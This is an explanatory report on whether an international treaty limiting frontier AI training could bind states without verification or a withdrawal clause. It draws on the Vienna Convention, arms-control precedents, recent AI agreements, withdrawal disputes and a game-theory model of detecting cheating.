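# Can a treaty without verification or a withdrawal clause bind dual-use AI?

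## What would it mean for a treaty to bind AI?

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. For more than a century, states have used treaties to limit the weapons they build, own or use in war, including poison gas and nuclear arms. Proposals for treaties on artificial intelligence mainly concern frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time. They range from modest duties, such as telling other governments about accidents, to outright bans. In late November 2026, the US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, VOA reported. President Donald Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

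Arms-control treaties often contain a verification procedure, an agreed way of gathering evidence and judging whether a party complies. The strongest procedures rely on a verification body, a standing organisation with the right to inspect, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency for nuclear material. Many treaties also have a withdrawal clause, which sets out how and when a party may leave. A treaty on AI might well have neither. Inspections would require governments to let foreigners into buildings full of commercial and military secrets, and drafters who want a promise to look permanent have a motive to omit a withdrawal clause. Whether such a treaty could still limit the training or deployment of frontier AI depends partly on what it means for a treaty to "bind" anyone.

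### Duty, conduct and assurance

In law, a treaty binds a state once the state has consented to it and the treaty is in force. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies the general rules, requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith once it is in force. The article does not make this duty depend on inspectors, penalties or an exit clause. A two-line promise between two governments binds them as fully as a convention with a long annex on inspections, provided that they meant to create a legal duty. If a party breaches the treaty, the others may demand that it stop and make good the damage, and within limits they may suspend their own obligations to it.

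People also use "bind" in a practical sense. In this sense, a treaty binds a state if the state acts differently than it would have without the treaty. A legal duty doesn't always have this effect. The Soviet Union had a legal duty not to make biological weapons while it ran a secret programme to make them. A state with no interest in a technology can sign a ban on it and change nothing. But a promise without legal force may greatly change how a company or ministry acts if customers or allies are watching.

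There is also assurance, which concerns what the other parties can reasonably believe. A government that cancels a forbidden training run and dismisses the team might still be unable to prove to its rivals that it hasn't moved the run elsewhere. A state that suspects a rival of training in secret has a motive to do the same, so a lack of assurance can lead even parties that would have preferred to comply to break the treaty.

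Verification and withdrawal clauses affect these senses of "bind" differently. A treaty without verification imposes the same legal duty as one with it, but it gives parties less assurance that others are complying, which in turn weakens its effect on their conduct. The absence of a withdrawal clause raises the legal question of how long the duty lasts and what can end it. It also reduces assurance, because the treaty sets no notice period, such as three months, to warn parties that another is leaving.

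Unlike a treaty, a political commitment, which is a public promise by states or companies, creates no legal obligation. A document's title is a poor guide to which kind it is, because under Article 2 of the Vienna Convention an instrument can be a treaty "whatever its particular designation". In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were a binding agreement, because the ministers had undertaken obligations in them rather than merely recording a discussion. Companies train most frontier models but cannot be parties to a treaty, so an AI treaty would reach them only through each state's own statutes, licences and prosecutors.

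### What a limit on AI would apply to

Training produces a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well on its training data. Anyone with the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model. Deployment means putting the model to use, for instance by selling access to it over a network or building it into a military planning system. A treaty could limit either training or deployment without limiting the other.

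"Compute" means computing power and also the amount of calculation done with it, a quantity that drafters can count. A compute threshold is a legal limit stated as the number of calculations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act already contains such a threshold and presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Training a model with ten times that amount, 10^26 FLOP, would take about 8,000 years on one chip that can do 10^15 calculations a second and in practice achieves 40 per cent of that. Finishing in a hundred days would require about 29,000 such chips, and therefore a large building, a great deal of electricity and a supplier of chips.

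AI hardware and AI models are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both permitted and forbidden purposes. The 29,000 chips could be used for the same hundred days to train ten smaller models, each under the threshold, or to answer customers' questions. A ban on the equipment would therefore block many uses that nobody wants to forbid, and a ban on one use is harder to check.

### Inspection and exit in five treaties

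Inspection and exit are separate choices. Drafters have combined them in all four possible ways, as five treaties on weapons and military activity show.

| Treaty | What it forbids | Inspection | Withdrawal clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Developing, making, holding or using chemical weapons | Yes. A standing body inspects declared sites, and a party may request a challenge inspection of another (Article IX) | Yes. 90 days' notice, if extraordinary events have jeopardised supreme interests (Article XVI) |
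| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Developing, making or holding biological weapons | No. A party may complain to the UN Security Council (Article VI) | Yes. Three months' notice, on the same ground (Article XIII) |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Military measures and nuclear explosions in Antarctica | Yes. Observers whom the parties appoint have free access at any time (Article VII) | No ordinary clause. Exit only in connection with amendments (Article XII) |
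| Geneva Protocol (1925) | Using chemical or biological weapons in war | No | No |
| Environmental modification convention, ENMOD (1977) | Hostile use of environmental modification with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects | No. A committee of experts may look into the facts at a party's request (Article V) | No |

The two weapons conventions at the top have a supreme-interests clause, which lets a party leave, after notice, if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. The party itself decides whether they do, though it has to state what the events were. The Antarctic Treaty, by contrast, has inspections but no inspectorate, since each of the leading parties appoints its own observers and sends them where it likes. It also gives parties no general right to withdraw, and the only exits involve amendments. A party that fails to ratify an agreed amendment within two years of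 its entry into force counts as having withdrawn. A party may also give notice if an amendment from a review conference is still not in force two years after the conference communicated it, and that notice takes another two years to take effect.

People cite the Biological Weapons Convention most often as a precedent for AI. A biology laboratory, like a data centre, can serve permitted and forbidden ends with much the same equipment, and the convention has no inspectors. But it does have an ordinary withdrawal clause, so its record, including the Soviet violations, is evidence about treaties without verification, not about treaties without a withdrawal clause.

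The Geneva Protocol and ENMOD are closer precedents for a treaty with neither verification nor a withdrawal clause, but they forbid only the use of a weapon, not its manufacture. When an army releases gas, the victims can report it and produce samples. A ban on training is more like a ban on manufacture, which happens indoors and on the maker's own territory. None of the five treaties bans manufacture while lacking both inspection and a withdrawal clause. A training ban that lacked both would have to combine the form of the Geneva Protocol with the kind of ban found in the Biological Weapons Convention.

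### A sample treaty

To test that combination, suppose that the United States, China and any other state that wants to join agree to a treaty with only three articles.

A treaty to bind AI could prohibit each party from training an AI model using more than 10^26 FLOP, or allowing anyone under its jurisdiction to do so. It could also prohibit parties from transferring such a model, or control over it, to anyone. The treaty would have unlimited duration.

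The figure in Article 1 is a placeholder, and the legal questions would be the same at a tenth or ten times the amount. The words "or allow anyone under its jurisdiction" matter more than the number, because they make each government responsible for its companies. A government that did no forbidden training itself but passed no law against it would be in breach as soon as a company on its territory did such training.

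Article 2 applies to models that cross the threshold, regardless of when they were trained. Otherwise it would rarely apply to parties that obey Article 1. Its wording follows Article I of the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the nuclear-weapon states undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to any recipient. But a party can transfer a model's weights and keep a copy, which it cannot do with a warhead, so it is far from obvious what "transfer" and "control" mean for AI models.

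Article 3 of the sample treaty gives it "unlimited duration", which means that it has no expiry date. The phrase alone does not settle whether a party may leave. The Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions use the same phrase, and the next paragraph of each gives parties a right to withdraw. ENMOD and the sample treaty use it without adding a withdrawal clause.

Equally important, the three articles contain no inspection procedure, complaint procedure or withdrawal clause. They also don't ban deployment, so a party that already had a model above the threshold could keep running it at home indefinitely, and only passing it on would be a breach. The sample treaty would be fully binding in law from the day it entered into force. It is still an open question whether it would change what the parties do, or give any of them grounds to believe that the others had changed.

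### What the AI agreements made so far require

Governments have begun to make agreements about AI, but the most formal of them hardly covers training. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention is a legally binding treaty that requires each party to adopt or maintain measures that keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures include managing risks, documenting systems that can significantly affect people's rights and giving those people a way to complain.

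These duties apply directly to public authorities and to companies that act for them. Each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to other private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, reproduces three such declarations. Norway chose the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the European Union will apply the principles through its AI Act. Article 16 comes closest to a prohibition, but it only requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses, so a government that makes the assessment and decides against a ban has complied.

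The convention's exclusions cover most of what the sample treaty addresses. The convention does not apply to national defence. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Because a training run is development of such a system, a company could train a model of any size, and a defence ministry could both train and deploy one, without falling under the convention.

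The parties monitor their own compliance. Each must set up an independent domestic mechanism to oversee it, and must report on its measures within two years of joining and periodically after that. The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, which, according to the Council of Europe's summary, determines how far the parties are implementing the provisions. The conference can make recommendations but has no inspectors. Disputes are to be settled by negotiation or other peaceful means. Under Article 35, a party may denounce the convention at any time and for any reason, and the withdrawal takes effect between three and four months later. Like the Biological Weapons Convention in the table above, this convention has a withdrawal clause and no inspections, but a departing party does not have to cite extraordinary events.

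The convention is not yet in force. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and on 23 October 2026 Overheid.nl still listed the EU as the only one of 21 signatories to have ratified. The convention can enter into force only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states, and a further wait of at least three months. Four ratifications were still missing in late October, so the earliest possible date was 1 February 2027. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have signed but not ratified.

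A signature still has some legal effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not become a party. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.hu, sets out this rule along with an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the AI convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of hard law, but for now it is mostly a signal, and signatories get credit for supporting it without yet having to change much at home. Of duty, conduct and assurance, the signatories so far have a limited duty and very little of the other two.

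A second treaty founded the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The aims in Xinhua's report are cooperation and global governance, so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", and the report mentions no limit on what a member may train. Membership has since grown to 37, according to *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The editorial contrasts the organisation with Pax Silica, a US-led grouping of 26 signatories that aims to secure AI supply chains and rests on a non-binding political declaration.

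The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 was signed by Mr Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, so it is not an agreement between states. "Super intelligence" is Mr Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. It sets out four layers of control, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and should have an internal team to check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the same thing, and a committee of the board should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems they reveal. Business Standard's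 *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither establishes a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single method of testing, so each company can choose its own.

People disagree about how much of the accord is even a promise. *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published in Homeland Security Newswire, examines the wording. It is by a former negotiator for CFIUS, the US government committee that screens foreign investment for security risks. By law, an agreement that CFIUS makes with a company has to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord's key sentence says that the signers "believe" each company "should" implement the controls. In the negotiator's view, any government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could ever show that a company had violated them. The firmer "will" appears only where the companies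 say that they will meet regularly to establish standards. That reading is a little too harsh, because the text quoted by The Western Journal also says "each of our companies are committed to doing this", and a signatory that never engaged an auditor would plainly have gone back on its word. But it would have broken no law. Mr Trump called the accord "morally binding", and in this report's terms it is a political commitment. It also sets no ceiling, so a company that monitors, audits and reports may train as large a model as it can afford.

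The United States and China, the two states whose consent an AI treaty would most need, have put less in writing. Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, and each government then published its own account of the results. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and an agreement to establish a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) prints this text beside the Chinese State Council's version. The two match closely, but the Chinese text has "AI" where the American one has "super intelligence", and it places the next exchange "in" November rather than "by" November.

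According to their statements, the two governments agreed to talk and to set up a line of communication. Neither statement specifies which incidents a government must report, or how soon. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on incidents that seriously harm people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. A working channel of this kind would let a government explain quickly that an attack was an accident, but it would give neither side assurance about what the other is training. Mr Trump also ruled out restraint, telling reporters after the summit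 that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought these limited results might already be close to the most that the relationship could bear.

The two presidents seem to have gone further when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA found the agreement in none of the written statements released after the talks. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a more general account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) repeats. In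 it, Mr Xi urged the two countries to work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", with no reference to armed forces.

The Shenzhen understanding could be legally binding even without a document. The Vienna Convention covers only written agreements, but its Article 3 preserves the legal force of unwritten ones, and in 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an oral assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat. The minister had made a note of what he said, whereas the public evidence for Shenzhen is a television interview in which one official gave two versions of the understanding. The first requires human involvement in "any military decisions" that involve AI. The second is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would leave every smaller action to the machine.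 As TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes, neither government has explained publicly how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. It is therefore unclear whether a commander who approved a machine's target list in bulk would comply. Unless both governments put the terms in writing, an accusation of breach would begin with an argument about what Trump and Xi had agreed.

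The United States and China are preparing one written instrument on a related subject, a memorandum of understanding about preventing accidents. Their armed forces were still working on it in November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), published in early December. Progress had been slow, amid differing views within the US administration, and the two presidents were due to meet again within days.

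## Can a state leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause?

Treaties without a withdrawal clause are common, especially in security matters. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* cites a 2010 study of 142 randomly sampled agreements. About 60 per cent of them had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements did not. International law's default rules for treaties without an exit clause are mostly in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. They make it hard, though not quite impossible, to leave lawfully.

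### The default rules

Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith. Under Article 27, a party cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach, so repealing its own limits on AI training does not release a state from the treaty. Article 42 allows a party to withdraw only as the treaty or the convention provides. The sample treaty does not provide for withdrawal, so a state would need to find grounds in the convention.

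The simplest route is Article 54, which lets a party leave at any time if all the other parties consent. If they don't, Article 56 covers treaties with no provision on termination or withdrawal. Under that article, a party is presumed to have no right to leave unless it establishes that the parties intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies such a right. It must then give at least twelve months' notice, compared with three months under the Biological Weapons Convention. It must comply with the treaty until the notice expires, and it remains responsible for any earlier breach. Under Article 44 it must also leave the whole treaty, so a party to the sample treaty could not drop the ban on training and keep the ban on transfer.

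Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties deals with material breach, which means either an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If a treaty has two parties, the injured one may suspend or terminate it. If it has more, the others can terminate it only by unanimous agreement, but any of them may suspend the treaty for itself if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". The International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that drafted the convention, had disarmament treaties in mind when it wrote the rule on suspension by a single party.

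Article 62 allows a party to leave because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do under the treaty. A party cannot rely on a change that resulted from its own breach.

Under Articles 65 to 67, the party must notify the others in writing of what it proposes to do and why, and give them at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. If nobody objects, it may carry out its proposal through a formal document, normally signed by the head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister. If anyone objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement.

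### Which states the rules bind

The United Nations' online treaty collection lists 118 parties to the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, including China, Russia, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Germany and Canada. The United States signed in 1970 but has never ratified, and France, India and Israel are not listed. The convention therefore does not apply as a treaty between the United States and China. The same rules can bind the two countries only as customary international law, meaning rules that states generally follow and accept as law.

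Much of the convention reflects custom, as the US State Department has long accepted, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) has said the same of the rules on breach and changed circumstances. The status of Article 56 is less certain. Helfer calls it an open question, though he cites the commentator Mark Villiger, who doubts that the article reflected custom in 1969 but argues that it has since become custom. American practice fits poorly with Villiger's view. In 2005 the United States withdrew, without a period of notice, from a protocol that gave the ICJ jurisdiction over consular disputes and had no withdrawal clause.

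Even some parties to the convention must rely on customary law with one another. China and Russia have rejected Article 66, which lets a party take most disputes about ending a treaty to a conciliation commission without the other side's consent. Britain and Japan responded that they would not treat the related rules, including Articles 54, 56, 60 and 62, as in force with any state that rejected it. If China tried to leave an AI treaty, Britain therefore could not rely on the convention itself and would have to show that each rule is customary law.

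### Does a disarmament treaty imply a right to leave?

The reference to a treaty's "nature" in Article 56 came out of a long disagreement among the drafters. In 1957 Gerald Fitzmaurice, who was preparing the commission's drafts, proposed that a treaty with no exit clause should last until all parties agreed to end it. He made exceptions for types of treaty that by their nature allow exit, such as alliances and trade agreements. In 1963 his successor, Humphrey Waldock, proposed two lists. States would be able to leave commercial treaties, alliances and the founding treaties of international organisations, among others, but not boundary treaties, peace treaties or "a treaty of disarmament".

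Waldock's lists divided the commission, which left them out of its final draft of 1966. That draft allowed exit only if the parties had intended to permit it. At the Vienna conference, Britain got the treaty's nature added as an alternative ground. Its delegate, Francis Vallat, indicated that this ground would apply to treaties "intrinsically temporary in character". In *Notification de la République populaire démocratique de Corée* (1997), a notice about North Korea's attempt to leave a human-rights treaty, the UN's lawyers relied on his remark. The final text of the Vienna Convention does not mention disarmament.

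Supporters of an implied right can argue that a disarmament treaty resembles an alliance. Both rest on judgements about military threats, which change, and few governments would knowingly promise to stay disarmed whatever their rivals did. During the 1963 talks on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Soviet Union thought a withdrawal clause unnecessary because any sovereign state could leave a treaty that threatened its interests. The Americans insisted on a clause, and the agreed text gives each party a right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty". The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the two weapons conventions repeat those words, which can be read as recognising a right that states already had.

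The same clauses also support the opposite conclusion. Arms-control negotiators know how to write a withdrawal clause, so when they leave one out they probably mean to. A supreme-interests clause also requires extraordinary events, whereas Article 56 sets no such test for a party with an implied right, so drafters who omitted the clause to make their promise look permanent would have made the treaty easier to leave. And a year's notice may not give a state enough time to recover a weapon it gave up in reliance on the treaty.

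Later scholars have not settled which treaties imply a right to leave, or how much evidence of the parties' intention is enough. They are closest to agreement on human-rights treaties. According to Helfer, most commentators think a state cannot withdraw from one that has no exit clause. For a disarmament treaty drafted today, Waldock's position seems stronger, because the negotiators could copy from more than sixty years of withdrawal clauses, but no court has decided the point. No state appears to have withdrawn from the Geneva Protocol or ENMOD, the closest precedents for the sample treaty, so evidence of how states treat the lack of a withdrawal clause has to come from other fields.

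### North Korea, the WHO and a dam on the Danube

On 23 August 1997 North Korea told the UN that it was withdrawing from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. A UN human-rights body had adopted a critical resolution two days earlier, and the foreign minister, Kim Yong Nam, called the withdrawal an act of self-defence that no international rule could restrict. North Korea was not a party to the Vienna Convention, but the UN's lawyers applied the convention's Article 56 anyway, as customary international law.

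The lawyers found no sign that the covenant's drafters had meant to allow withdrawal. Its optional protocol, which the same negotiators prepared at the same time, has a withdrawal clause, and so does the convention on racial discrimination that the General Assembly had adopted a year earlier. The lawyers therefore concluded that the drafters had deliberately left such a clause out of the covenant. They also thought that the nature of a human-rights treaty did not imply a right to leave, and that a critical resolution was not a fundamental change of circumstances. In their view, North Korea could leave only if every other party consented. Helfer reports that at least Denmark formally refused.

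That autumn, the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, reached the same conclusion in *CCPR General Comment No. 26* (1997). It too applied Article 56 as customary law, and it added that the covenant's rights belong to the people of each country, so a government cannot take them away by leaving. North Korea at first stood by its withdrawal, but it submitted an overdue report to the committee in 2000 and took part in the examination of that report the following year.

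Only half of this reasoning applies to AI. A ban on large training runs gives no rights to individuals, so the committee's added argument has no obvious counterpart. The comparison with neighbouring treaties applies even more strongly, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty and both weapons conventions have withdrawal clauses that the drafters of an AI treaty could hardly have overlooked.

Other states have simply left such treaties. In 1971 Senegal gave notice that it was withdrawing from two law of the sea conventions that had no exit clause, arguing that they favoured rich fishing nations. Britain replied that the conventions did not permit withdrawal and that it did not accept the notice as valid. The objection preserved Britain's legal position but could not make Senegal comply.

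The World Health Organization (WHO) has faced the problem more often. Its constitution has no withdrawal clause, and according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Can the US Leave the WHO?*, the drafters apparently meant to exclude a general right to leave. When seven Soviet-bloc states announced their departure in 1949 and 1950, the organisation called them "inactive members". They returned a few years later without having to rejoin, and paid only a fraction of their arrears.

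Argentina gave notice in March 2025 that it was withdrawing from the World Health Organization (WHO). It relied on Articles 54 and 56 of the Vienna Convention, according to Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist*. The WHO's director-general disagreed. His report concluded that members have no general right to withdraw, based on the drafting history, the Soviet-bloc cases and Article 56, according to Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?*

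The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members sit, considered Argentina's exit on 22 May 2026. Paraguay proposed that the assembly recognise the exit, and a group led by Norway resisted. The compromise, summarised in WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*, took note of Argentina's letter and declared that "no further action at this stage is desirable". Sassmannshausen's *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina’s Withdrawal From WHO* (2026) reports this as a refusal to recognise the exit, while the Petrie-Flom Center's *Making Argentina Less Safe* (2026) says the assembly "formally acknowledged" it. Sassmannshausen's account fits the events better, because the assembly did not adopt Paraguay's proposal to recognise the exit. Waldock had listed the founding treaties of international organisations among the treaties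 that states could leave. If the WHO's members will not recognise a right to leave even one of those, a party to a disarmament treaty has less reason to expect recognition.

The American case is different because the United States reserved the right to leave when it accepted the WHO's constitution in 1948. It had to give a year's notice and meet its financial obligations for the current fiscal year, terms the WHO's assembly approved unanimously. President Trump's administration gave notice in January 2025 and stopped paying, and in practice the United States has left. Just Security argues, however, that payment is a condition of leaving and that the United States is therefore still a member. The WHO has taken the same view, and its assembly moved in May 2026 to suspend American voting rights by 2027 over the arrears, as Sassmannshausen reports.

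None of these disputes went to court, but a dispute over a dam project did. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of locks and dams on the Danube at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary later abandoned its share of the work, and in May 1992 it gave six days' notice that it was ending the treaty. Its reasons were that communism had collapsed, the project no longer made economic sense and scientists had learned more about the environmental risks.

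In September 1997, the ICJ rejected all of Hungary's grounds for ending the treaty. The treaty had no termination clause, and the court saw no sign that the parties had meant to allow withdrawal, so Hungary could end it only on the limited grounds in the Vienna Convention. On changed circumstances, the court held that political upheaval was not closely enough connected with the treaty's purpose and that advances in environmental knowledge were not completely unforeseen. Even together, the changes did not radically transform the parties' remaining obligations. The court added that changed circumstances should end a treaty only in exceptional cases. It also found that both sides had broken the treaty, Hungary by abandoning the works and Czechoslovakia by diverting the river, but that the treaty had survived both breaches.

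### Trying to leave the sample treaty

Suppose the sample treaty has twenty parties, including the United States and China. A Chinese company releases a model, and the US government concludes from it that the military balance has shifted. The United States now wants to leave the treaty to train a larger model. The analysis would be the same if China wanted to leave because of an American model.

Under Article 54, the United States needs the consent of the nineteen other parties to leave. China has little reason to consent while it is ahead, and any of the others could also refuse. A joint decision to raise the threshold might attract more support, but it would keep the United States in the treaty.

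The United States could next invoke Article 56. China could argue that Article 56 and its two exceptions do not apply, because the "unlimited duration" in Article 3 of the sample treaty is itself a provision on termination. That reads too much into the phrase, which the two weapons conventions combine with a right to withdraw. But the comparison also hurts the United States, because the sample treaty's negotiators adopted the phrase and left out the right that normally follows it. The American claim would probably fail unless the negotiating record contains evidence that the parties expected to be able to leave. Even if it succeeded, the United States would have to obey the ban for another twelve months, long enough for a rival outside the treaty to complete three 100-day training runs in succession.

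Material breach gives the United States its best chance of release from the treaty, but only if the Chinese model is illegal. If the company used more than 10^26 FLOP after the treaty took effect, China has violated the central provision, and the United States may suspend the treaty for itself under the rule written with disarmament in mind. It could then train its own model. It could not terminate the treaty unless all the parties other than China agreed, though it could have done so alone if the United States and China had been the only parties. The United States would also have to act fairly promptly, because under Article 45 a state that knows of a breach and keeps acting as if none had occurred can lose the right to invoke it.

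But the model may be legal. The company may have stayed below the threshold by using better training methods, or trained the model before the treaty took effect. Article 1 limits calculations, not capability, so a model can upset the military balance without breaching the treaty. If the United States suspended the treaty on suspicion and was wrong, its own training run would breach the treaty.

The remaining ground, changed circumstances, would very probably fail after the Danube ruling. The parties made the treaty precisely because they expected models to improve, so a state could not rely on improvements in its rivals' models. It would do better to argue that the treaty relied on a link between computing power and capability, and that new methods have broken that link. A limit of 10^26 FLOP no longer restrains anyone if a tenth of that amount produces an equally dangerous model. Still,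 researchers have measured gains in training efficiency for years, so the parties could hardly call the change unforeseen. The change also doesn't transform what they have to do, since refraining from a large training run is the same act as before, even if refraining has become more dangerous.

As a last resort, the United States could plead necessity, a defence in customary international law for a state that breaks a rule because it has no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Hungary tried this too, but the court held that necessity can at most excuse a failure to perform while the danger lasts, and does not end the treaty.

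A cautious government would therefore deal with exit before it joined. It could state during the negotiations that it understood the treaty to permit withdrawal. If the others accepted this, the record would be good evidence under Article 56 that the parties intended to allow withdrawal. Or it could copy the American approach of 1948 and join on the condition that it may leave. Article 20 of the Vienna Convention would require all the parties to accept such a condition if the treaty was among few states and depended on everyone's full participation. China might well refuse unless it got the same right, and the parties would then be negotiating a withdrawal clause.

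### Who would decide

If the United States announced its departure and China objected, probably no court could settle the dispute. The sample treaty gives no court jurisdiction. The United States ended its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and neither China nor Russia accepts it. Conciliation under Article 66 is unavailable because China has rejected it and the United States is not a party to the convention. Even if it were available, the conciliation commission's report would not be binding. The UN General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, which would carry weight but not be binding. Both governments have a veto in the Security Council.

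The parties might ask the UN secretary-general to act as depositary, the official who keeps a treaty's records and passes on notices. In that role, the UN announced in 1997 that North Korea was still a party to the covenant. A depositary can continue to list a state as a party but has no power to make it comply.

A country's executive would usually decide whether to leave the treaty. *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* (Helfer, 2019) counts only 43 of 190 written constitutions with any provision on leaving treaties, and in most countries the executive has acted alone. President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan this way, and the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge in December 1979 without ruling on whether he had the power to do so.

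Each of the other parties would have to judge for itself whether the withdrawal was lawful. If it was not, the United States would still be bound, and its repudiation would be a material breach. China and the others could then lawfully suspend the treaty and begin training larger models.

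## Why would a state keep a promise that nobody can check?

If one party to the sample treaty trains larger models, the others can do the same. That prospect is the main reason for a self-interested government to keep the treaty, but it does not deter a government that expects to cheat unnoticed. How reliably governments keep the promise therefore depends mainly on how soon the others would discover a violation and how much of its gain the violator would keep afterwards.

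Game theorists study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose many times between restraint and cheating, and each gains in the short run by cheating. According to the political scientist Xinyuan Dai, this model has largely shaped research on international institutions since the mid-1980s. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies a one-round version to AI. In that version, each state cares about its capability relative to its rival's, so a state that pauses alone loses ground, and both keep racing. Repetition can change that result, because a state that cheats may lose the other's restraint in later rounds.

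### How long cheating can stay hidden

Suppose the United States and China are the only parties, and the treaty runs for an indefinite number of periods. While both show restraint, each gets a payoff of R per period. A state that cheats gets a higher payoff, T, until the other finds out. The other then races too, and from then on each gets P, which is lower than R. How much a state cares about the future is given by δ (delta), the weight it puts on the next period compared with the current one. If δ is 0.9, a payoff in the next period counts for 90 per cent of the same payoff now, and a payoff two periods away for 81 per cent.

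A state that always complies gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats gets T during the detection lag, the L periods before the other side discovers the violation, and P afterwards. Its total is

T(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) + Pδ^L/(1 − δ).

Complying is worth at least as much as cheating if

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

A state deciding whether to keep its promise can compare what it would gain by cheating with what it would lose when the other side finds out. The longer the punishment is delayed, the less it counts.

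With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5. The left-hand side is 0.53 for a lag of six periods and 0.48 for seven, so a state does better by complying with a lag of six periods but not seven. The total payoff from complying is 30, while the payoff from cheating is 28.7 with a six-period lag and 30.9 with a seven-period lag. If a period is a year, the other side has up to six years to notice the cheating. This limit is sensitive to δ. If each government also sees a 10 per cent chance per period that the treaty will collapse for an unrelated reason, δ falls to 0.81 and the tolerable lag halves to three periods.

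A government can rarely predict when a rival will find out. In another version of the model, each period of cheating carries a probability q of discovery, and restraint holds if

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/(δ(R − P)).

With the same numbers, q has to be at least about 11 per cent. At that rate cheating lasts nine periods on average, longer than the six-period limit for a fixed lag. The average can be longer because discovery might come early, and early losses count for more.

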